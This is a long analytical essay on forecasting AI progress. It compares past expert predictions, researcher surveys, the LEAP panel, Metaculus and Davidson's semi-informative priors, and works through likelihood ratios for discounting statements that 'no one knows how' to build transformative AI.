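The later pessimists mostly made claims about particular tasks. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. It took 19 years. In May 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in *Wired* that it might take ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 22 months later. Coulom overestimated the wait even though, like Wilbur Wright, he knew the problem about as well as anyone.

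Experts made similar errors about language. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no system trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots trained mainly on text were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

Short deadlines make experts more careful. The panel that Yudkowsky questioned hesitated to name anything that nobody could do within two years. One of its two answers, that no system would score 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, turned out to be right. By Yudkowsky's account, about a year of the two-year period remained in October 2017, and the best systems still scored only about 70 percent in early 2019. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90 percent that July in *WinoGrande* (2019), so the same prediction would have been wrong if it had covered three years.

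The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, 15 months later.

Surveys are better evidence than a list of remembered failures, because someone collects the answers before anyone knows the outcome.

### Surveys of AI researchers

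Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues have run three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
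|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues published the first survey in 2017, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The researchers surveyed expected machines to be able to do all tasks 44 years from then and all occupations 121 years from then. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later. The researchers evidently had no settled forecast to report, and anyone who quotes one of these dates without the wording of its question leaves out a large part of the result.

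Respondents' forecasts of when AI could do all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. No one solved the problem of AGI that year, so respondents seem to have reacted to a visible success, as Hilbert did when he ranked his three problems.

In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), researchers also gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, within 27 years, or by 2050. AI did the second in less than three years. At a constant hazard, an even chance within 27 years means about a 7 percent chance within three, so the forecast implied that success this early was unlikely but possible.

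The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers a different question for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research: how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. As with LeCun's view of LLMs, a person can hold this opinion and still expect AGI soon.

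### The LEAP panel and the Millennium problems

The best test so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy to make regular forecasts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel, known as LEAP, also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

One question asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts took part in that round, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their answers can be compared with the chance that *anyone* would solve one of the six open problems, with or without AI, if past rates continued:

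| Deadline | Median expert, for AI | Middle half of experts | Anyone, at 1% a year per problem | Anyone, at the list's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 13% | 9% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 27% | 19% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 60% | 45% |

Between 2000 and the survey, one problem on the list was solved in about 154 problem-years, a rate of 0.65 percent per problem per year. The median expert's figures are close to those in both columns on the right. So the typical expert predicted roughly what history would suggest if AI took part in nearly every future solution but hardly made solutions more frequent.

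The written explanations partly fit this reading. Murphy and colleagues report that many experts with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Experts with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI made them irrelevant.

OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September 2026, 51 weeks after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Both came more than a year before the deadline that the median expert had given a 10 percent chance of being met. The Pioneer quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying of the attempt on all six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

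The correct answer for 2027 may still be no. The institute will count a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports one. If people and AI worked together, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The day after the announcement, TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted that Clay had not accepted the solution. Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and Grigori Perelman waited more than seven. If the institute waits for Clay's formal acceptance, even a correct proof from September 2026 will be too late for 2027.

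Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival to the Riemann proof without AI, and that mathematicians are still checking the 900-page draft. If it is correct, the five judges might decide that people could have proved the result without AI.

The 10 percent figure combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about Clay's procedures, and nobody can separate the two. The 20 percent figure for 2030 is a better measure of what experts thought AI could do, because the later deadline left about three years for a solution to appear, even with Clay's two-year wait.

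Many of the pessimists also claimed that current methods could not solve the problems. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the current kind of AI could apply known techniques but apparently couldn't manage the "deep creativity required". Several others thought the problems needed entirely new architectures. The claim has held up badly, though a sceptic could argue that thousands of cooperating agents checking their work in Lean are not what anyone meant by the methods of 2025.

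### One superforecaster's reasoning

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters.

Mayland started with the rules, found the two-year wait, and put the chance for 2027 close to zero. Readers can infer almost nothing about his view of AI from that number, and he may well be proved right.

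The interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, but Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prize. They were about 100 years old on average, and people had solved only one. This would lower the rate to about one solution in 700 problem-years, or 0.14 percent a year per problem.

His correction goes too far because it counts the years before 2000. Clay chose only problems that were still open in 2000, so none could have been solved earlier, and counting those years makes the rate of solution too low. The years since 2000 give a fairer rate, though one solution is very little to base it on.

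A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast more than the base rate did. Hassabis said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and decided to give the remark considerable weight. Mayland also thought very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040.

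Hassabis predicted roughly the right date, although a rival company achieved the result first. Five months after his remark, Clay's president said AI was very far from contributing anything serious. In the two-stage model, a person who has seen a promising approach knows more than a person who hasn't, and Hassabis, who was better placed to know, was closer to the truth. But company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, and one accurate prediction doesn't make their others reliable.

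### Metaculus

In November 2025, the 230 users of the forecasting site Metaculus who had answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38 percent. On related questions, the median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031, with a one-in-four chance before October 2028. The median date was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP.

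A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. When 14 people had answered it, the median was December 2033. By November 2025, 20 people had answered, and the median had moved to June 2035. With so few people, the change may mean only that a few cautious forecasters joined. The solution to Navier–Stokes came about ten months after November 2025.

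Another group did much better. The 182 people who answered Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* put the chance at 58 percent before the question closed. That is more than twice the chance implied by the forecast of September 2031 for nearly the same event. Metaculus' forecast therefore depends on which question someone looks up, and citing only the 58 percent after the event would be as misleading as citing only Kelvin's letter.

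### Forecasts of test scores

Tests of AI systems produce many results that can be compared with forecasts, whereas the solution of a Millennium problem is a single event. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13 percent, but it was 50 percent.

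The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls a similar finding, which the institute published in September 2025. In a tournament held in 2022, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

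| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY | 44% | 20% |

The superforecasters did worse on all three, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions the institute checked. Both groups had expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

LEAP's experts again underestimated AI progress in late 2025. They expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. So AI had improved, but by less than the jump in the best single score suggested.

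In spring 2026, the experts predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Public figures in AI, by contrast, have often overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been decided by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five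 years. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so one success in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such people are right. The difference from the panels makes sense, because the panels underestimated scores on well-defined tests, while most of the failed predictions were about AI replacing people at work.

### What one success can discredit

If experts judge probabilities well, one in five of the events they give a 20 percent chance will happen. The fact that one such event happened therefore can't show that the forecast was bad. It can only be evidence for forecasts that gave a higher number.

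A quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI at least an even chance by 2030. A forecast of exactly 50 percent is 2.5 times the median expert's 20 percent. The early date raises that ratio to 3, because at a constant hazard, 20 percent by the end of 2030 implies about 4 percent for the first year, and 50 percent implies about 12 percent. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now put 75 percent on the more optimistic one.

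The second proof, ten weeks later, adds little evidence against the forecasts if the experts believed that once AI solved one problem, it would soon solve others. They could consistently have believed this while thinking that AI probably wouldn't solve any soon, because the experts estimated only the chance that it would solve at least one. If the problems were independent, the second proof would be far more damaging, since the median forecast would have implied about a 1 in 1,000 chance of two solutions by late November.

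All 277 experts were forecasting the same event, so it doesn't count as 277 separate failures. The test scores matter more because they add misses in the same direction, starting in 2021. Those misses aren't independent either, since they have a common cause, faster progress than people expected. Together they are still good evidence that experts and superforecasters have been too slow to raise their forecasts for tasks with checkable answers.

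### Why mathematics doesn't settle the larger question

Some people think the Riemann proof shows that very powerful AI is close. Williams quotes Yudkowsky, who said people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams himself is unsure, because the ability to solve such a problem may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

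The LEAP experts had expected AI's abilities to develop unevenly. In the same round as the Millennium question, they predicted what share of the panel would still call various weaknesses serious at the end of 2030. The median prediction was 20 percent for long-term memory, 30 percent for shallow reasoning, 50 percent for both generalization and working in the physical world, and 55 percent for metacognition, which covered a system's knowledge of its own limits and its ability to keep learning. One forecaster wrote about metacognition, "I don't know how to solve this", referring to reinforcement learning. Neither proof refutes this no-known-approach statement.

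Transformative AI also has to change the economy, and using a technology widely takes longer than inventing it. A forecaster can therefore be right to expect a proof soon but a slow economic transformation. Mayland, who compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, was twice as optimistic as the typical expert about a Millennium problem being solved by 2030. But he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' 7 percent, because he thought companies would have to deal with regulators city by city.

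### Current timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert's median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

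The condition is easy to overlook, but multiplying by 80 percent to account for it gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until around 2057. These figures are approximate because the panel's medians need not be consistent with each other the way one person's forecasts should be.

In the same survey, experts gave on average a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have at least as much impact as agriculture or the industrial revolution. An impact that large is close to the definition of transformative AI, and the experts thought it more likely than AGI, which they gave about a 20 percent chance by 2039. They may believe that systems well short of AGI could transform society. They may also have answered the two questions without comparing them, as Grace's respondents seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

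For LEAP's best-known figure, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid," with AI surpassing the best human minds. The average answer was 23 percent. In 2025 the institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but an expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would not choose that description. Readers objected, and the institute revised its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

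The AI Futures Project, a small group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other extreme. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

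| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Impact at least like the industrial revolution's | 35% by 2040 |
| Grace's respondents | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2047 |
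| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, in the opinion of most of the panel | About 40% by 2050 |

Different milestones explain only part of this range. The AI Futures update comes from a handful of people who study rapid progress and were probably drawn to the subject because they expected it. The LEAP experts are a much broader group, but their panel has repeatedly underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. They also gave these answers several months before AI solved its first Millennium problem. Between 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts did, but most people in both groups changed their answers only slightly.

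## Using problem-solving rates to set a prior for transformative AI

Most of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel comes from how they interpret current AI systems. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) asks when someone should expect AGI if they ignore those systems. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody had built AGI. This person's forecast is a prior that other evidence can raise or lower. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a human doing the same task, which brings it close to transformative AI.

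### How the model works

Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is, so the forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. Davidson starts the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field.

The initial guess is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort as judged before any failures. If it is 1/N, the forecaster can pretend to have already seen N trials, one of which succeeded. Davidson calls this imaginary success a virtual success. After n real failures, the record is one success in N + n trials, so the chance of success next year is 1/(N + n).

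For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure. The first year fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the second with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance that all of the next k years fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k). The chance of success is therefore:

P(AGI within k years) = k/(N − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's best guess for the chance of building AGI in the first year of trying was 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 2036 was 16 years away, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent. Laplace's rule uses the same formula but starts with a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which is why Davidson rejected it. It gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

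The other inputs matter less. With half a virtual success instead of one, failures lower the estimate twice as fast, but it falls only from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. Starting the count in 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, raises it to 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2 percent, but this treats a year of the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, he got 3.1 percent.

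With N = 300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected to wait for centuries learns little from the first 70 years. Someone who began at 1 in 10 would now be at 1 in 80. For the chance of AGI within the next ten years to be only 1 percent, N would have to be about 920, so someone would have to have thought in 1956 that AGI would more likely than not take more than nine centuries. Seventy years of failure therefore can't justify near-certainty that the next ten will fail too. They do limit optimism, because with one virtual success and a start in 1956, no value of N gives more than a 12.5 percent chance of AGI within those ten years.

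### Four reference classes

Davidson based the first-trial probability on four classes of past and possible future achievements:

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if conservative, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
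| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten such projects, of which fewer than 0.5 should succeed in ten years | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 if fewer than 0.25 should succeed | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in all of history, with more weight on years of fast progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The AI Impacts data | About 1/170 | Least informative |

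He said the data on conjectures were better than the data for any other class, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The evidence he considered most relevant is much less precise. He thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The 75-year median is especially hard to interpret. Davidson's supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, counts steam power as taking from 1712, when the first commercial engine appeared, to 1860, when steam supplied 80 percent of American power. It counts solar power from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when solar supplied 2.6 percent of the world's electricity. Both periods start with a working machine, so they measure how long the technology took to improve and spread. The period for nuclear power starts in 1930, before physicists knew about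 the strong nuclear force, and ends with the first power plant in 1951. Only cases like nuclear power include the time it took to find an approach, which is what "nobody knows how" is about.

Davidson's formula also lowers the figure for conjectures. Under the constant hazard that AI Impacts found, a conjecture that has been open for 70 years still has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved next year. Davidson's formula reduces that chance to 1 in 240 after 70 years without a solution. Over ten years, the constant hazard gives a 5.8 percent chance and the formula gives 4.0 percent. The formula gives lower chances because it allows for the possibility that AGI is much harder than a typical member of the class.

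### The prior at the end of 2026

There have now been 70 failed years, so the formula gives:

| First-trial probability | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1/170 (conjectures) | 0.8% | 4.0% | 11% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's best guess) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 1/1000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

These figures take no account of anything known about AI except that AGI has not arrived. They would be the same however capable the AI systems of 2026 were, short of AGI, so they are a starting point that should be adjusted for what current systems can do. In 2021, Davidson thought that leaving out such evidence made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then clearly several years from AGI. It is much less clear now whether including it would raise or lower the figures.

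Comparing Davidson's priors with the LEAP panel's forecast gives some idea of how much evidence forecasters think they have. The panel's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Davidson's formula gives 3.4 percent for the same 13 years with N = 300, and 5.2 percent with N = 170. To reach the experts' figure, their knowledge about AI has to multiply the odds by about seven from the first prior, or about five from the second. That likelihood ratio is reasonable for a decade in which programs went from struggling with pronouns to proving famous conjectures. But the panel's definition of AGI allows a higher cost than Davidson's, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

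### How closely building AI resembles proving a conjecture

A conjecture may be impossible to prove, either because it is false or because the usual axioms can't settle it. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, which makes eventual success more likely for AGI than for an arbitrary conjecture. But this is little evidence of how soon AGI will be built. Birds flew for millions of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Davidson's supplement also notes that the existence of brains doesn't settle whether intelligence is possible in anything other than living tissue.

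Engineers can also benefit from partial success. A program that does a tenth of office work can earn money to fund the next one, whereas an almost complete proof doesn't establish the theorem or bring in revenue to help finish it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

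Because progress is partial, it is harder to say what counts as one "trial". A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, objected that there is no clear-cut first trial at AGI and called the model "useless". But the model doesn't really need separate trials. Davidson points out that the formula can instead be treated as a forecast of the total time needed, with an even chance of success within N − 1 years. The more serious weakness is that the choice of N is still subjective.

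AGI can be built in more than one way, and under Davidson's definition a collection of narrow programs would count if together they covered nearly every task. This flexibility makes the goal easier to reach, but the standard is higher than for a mathematical conjecture. A conjecture needs to be proved only once, at any cost, while AGI has to do many different tasks reliably and cheaply.

The resources are very different too. The number of mathematicians per conjecture may not have changed much, whereas AI research has grown quickly. Davidson reports that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by an average of 11.4 percent a year over two decades. He also estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. If success depends on effort, a year of AI research in 2026 should count for more than a year in 1960.

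### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson allowed for this by redefining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

The rate of growth therefore has to be compared with what is normal. The effective number of American researchers in all fields grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by 11 percent. At that pace, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about 2.5 years in a typical field (ln 1.11/ln 1.043). The 64 years to 2020 become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. Putting these into the formula with N = 300 gives:

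40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8 percent

This is Davidson's central estimate for researcher trials, nearly double the 4.2 percent for calendar years. From the end of 2026, the same method gives 5 percent for the next ten years, compared with 2.6 percent for calendar years.

He also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To relate computation to research, he used a finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. This suggested that doubling all past research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This method gave a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion.

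His central estimate for computation was higher still, at 15 percent, because he also compared AI training with biology. He used his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated that nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations over all of evolution. Some of these calculations start counting failures only from when developers could afford to run something as powerful as a brain for a couple of weeks, which excludes nearly all past failures. The biological comparisons are speculative, and the largest training runs have since used well over 10^24 operations without producing AGI.

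Fast growth in effort raises the chance of success in future years, but it also makes past failures count for more. Davidson combined the three kinds of trial, with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and got an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. By his definition it had not, so 4.6 percent is closer to what his central assumptions now imply. Those assumptions include his 2021 forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036.

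### When AI does some of the research

None of Davidson's trials counts work done by AI itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

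The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. AI has improved fastest on well-specified tasks, but AGI also has to handle poorly specified ones.

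A rough way to include this in the prior is to let each of the next ten years count as several ordinary ones:

| Pace of research from 2027 to 2036 | N = 170 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Twice as fast | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Three times as fast | 11% | 7.5% |

A constant threefold speed-up over the whole decade still leaves the chance near or below 10 percent. But the speed-up will grow if better AI accelerates AI research. In an extreme hypothetical case, research runs at twice the old rate in 2027 and its pace doubles every year after that. The next ten years would then contain about 2,000 years of research at the old rate, and the formula would give 85 percent even with N = 300.

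METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. One company's results over about a year can't show whether the acceleration will continue for ten years, but that question matters far more than the choice between 1/170 and 1/300.

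### Reasons for a lower prior

Davidson chose his 11 technologies because they had succeeded. Past scientists also pursued many projects that came to nothing, and in 1956 AGI might have looked more like those. Davidson replied that a year counts as a trial only if a serious field makes a sustained effort, and that researchers usually abandon hopeless projects. But fusion researchers have kept going for about 70 years without producing a power station, so persistence is weak evidence that success is near. Davidson cut his conservative estimate by a factor of three to allow for having selected successes. The 1/300 figure already includes this correction, so applying it again would double-count the selection effect.

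The chance is also lower if AGI requires several separate achievements. Suppose that at the end of 2020 some number of independent goals remained, and that each had been as easy to reach as Laplace's rule implies. Davidson calculated the chance that researchers would meet all of them:

| Goals remaining in 2020 | All met by 2036 | All met by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
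| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

Bouchard's list of six unsolved problems would make the chance of transformative AI by 2036 tiny. This is probably the best statistical argument for being confident that it won't arrive in the next ten years, but it depends heavily on the problems being independent. If the same improvement in training helps with memory, planning and reliability, solving one of these problems makes it more likely that the others will be solved. If the problems were strictly independent, researchers who had solved 997 out of 1,000 would have learned nothing about how hard the last three were.

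The claim that AGI needs many ideas lowers the forecast only when it comes with evidence that several of them are still missing. Davidson tried a version in which AGI needs several achievements but nobody knows how many of them have already been made. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25 percent, and the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Needing many achievements makes success in the 1960s very unlikely, so more of the probability falls in later decades, including the present one.

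Finally, AGI may never be built. If the forecaster gave this a 20 percent chance in 1956, 70 years of failure raise it to about 24 percent, and the chance of AGI within the next ten years falls from 2.6 percent to 2.0 percent. The change is small because a 70-year wait is unsurprising even if AGI is possible. A halt to research would have a larger effect, since a year when nobody works on AGI doesn't count as a trial.

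## How far to discount the testimony

After choosing a prior and adjusting it for what current AI systems can do, a forecaster may hear an expert say that nobody knows how to build transformative AI. The forecaster can discount that statement by giving it a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than its wording suggests.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The evidence is most consistent about time horizons. Even a true report that no approach exists is weak evidence about whether success will come by a date much further away than the lead time. The two-stage model shows this when we divide the odds of success after hearing each statement by the odds before. The last column gives the rough ratios from the six famous proofs.

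| Success within | Expert who is never wrong (model) | Fallible expert (model) | True report (six proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 30 years | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

The model's ratios barely change when the mean lead time rises from two years to ten, although the forecasts change a lot. The model's inputs are invented and six proofs are very few, so the similarity between the columns is only mild support.

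The evidence conflicts on how much an expert's pessimism should lower a forecast. Wilbur Wright was pessimistic two years before he flew, and experts were pessimistic before all six proofs, which suggests a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning that pessimism should barely change the forecast. Tetlock's political experts did much better. Their claims that an outcome was impossible had a ratio of about 0.35, which would lower a 50 percent forecast to 26 percent.

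Much of this clash arises because Wright was expressing a mood, while Tetlock's experts were rating the chance of a defined event by a deadline. Both numbers also need correcting, because people remember Wright's remark for being wrong, and many of the outcomes Tetlock's experts dismissed were probably easy to rule out.

Recent forecasts about AI have tended to be too pessimistic, at least for tasks with checkable answers, as the LEAP panel's forecast for the Millennium problems illustrates. But the error isn't uniform. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Raising every forecast to correct for pessimism would have made the benchmark forecasts worse.

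### Weights for four kinds of statement

These weights are for success within ten years:

| Statement | Suggested likelihood ratio | A 50% forecast becomes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem rules out the actual goal | 0.01 or less | 1% or less | Data on a few old cases, plus judgement that the theorem applies |
| A named obstacle, with reasons why it will take long to overcome | 0.4–0.7 | 29–41% | Low end from the model and the six proofs, the rest judgement |
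| A bare "no one knows how" | About 0.8 | 44% | The model with invented inputs, so judgement |
| A feeling that the problem is very hard | 0.9–1 | 47–50% | Judgement, guided by case histories |

Nobody has a theorem of this kind about AGI. Most serious sceptics belong in the second row, but naming an obstacle isn't enough to justify the lower ratios. Wilbur Wright correctly named balance and steering as the obstacles to flight in 1901, and the brothers solved both within about two years. The expert also needs reasons to think that every route runs into the obstacle and that overcoming it takes years. Arguments about how fast anyone can build chip factories and power stations can meet both conditions, because construction times are on record, but no such record shows how long a missing idea will take to find.

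Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance within ten years, or odds of 1 to 1. A bare "no one knows how" from a fallible expert has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers the odds to 0.8 to 1 and the forecast to 44 percent. If the expert would certainly know of any workable approach, the ratio is 0.44 and the forecast falls to about 31 percent. Some listeners would drop to 5 percent, which takes a ratio of about 0.05. They would have to think the expert is 19 times as likely to say this if transformative AI is more than ten years away as if it is closer.

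The example assumes that the 50 percent doesn't already include the expert's opinion. If the figure comes from a survey of AI researchers, it already includes the pessimists' views, because those who saw no approach presumably gave late dates.

### Five experts who read the same papers

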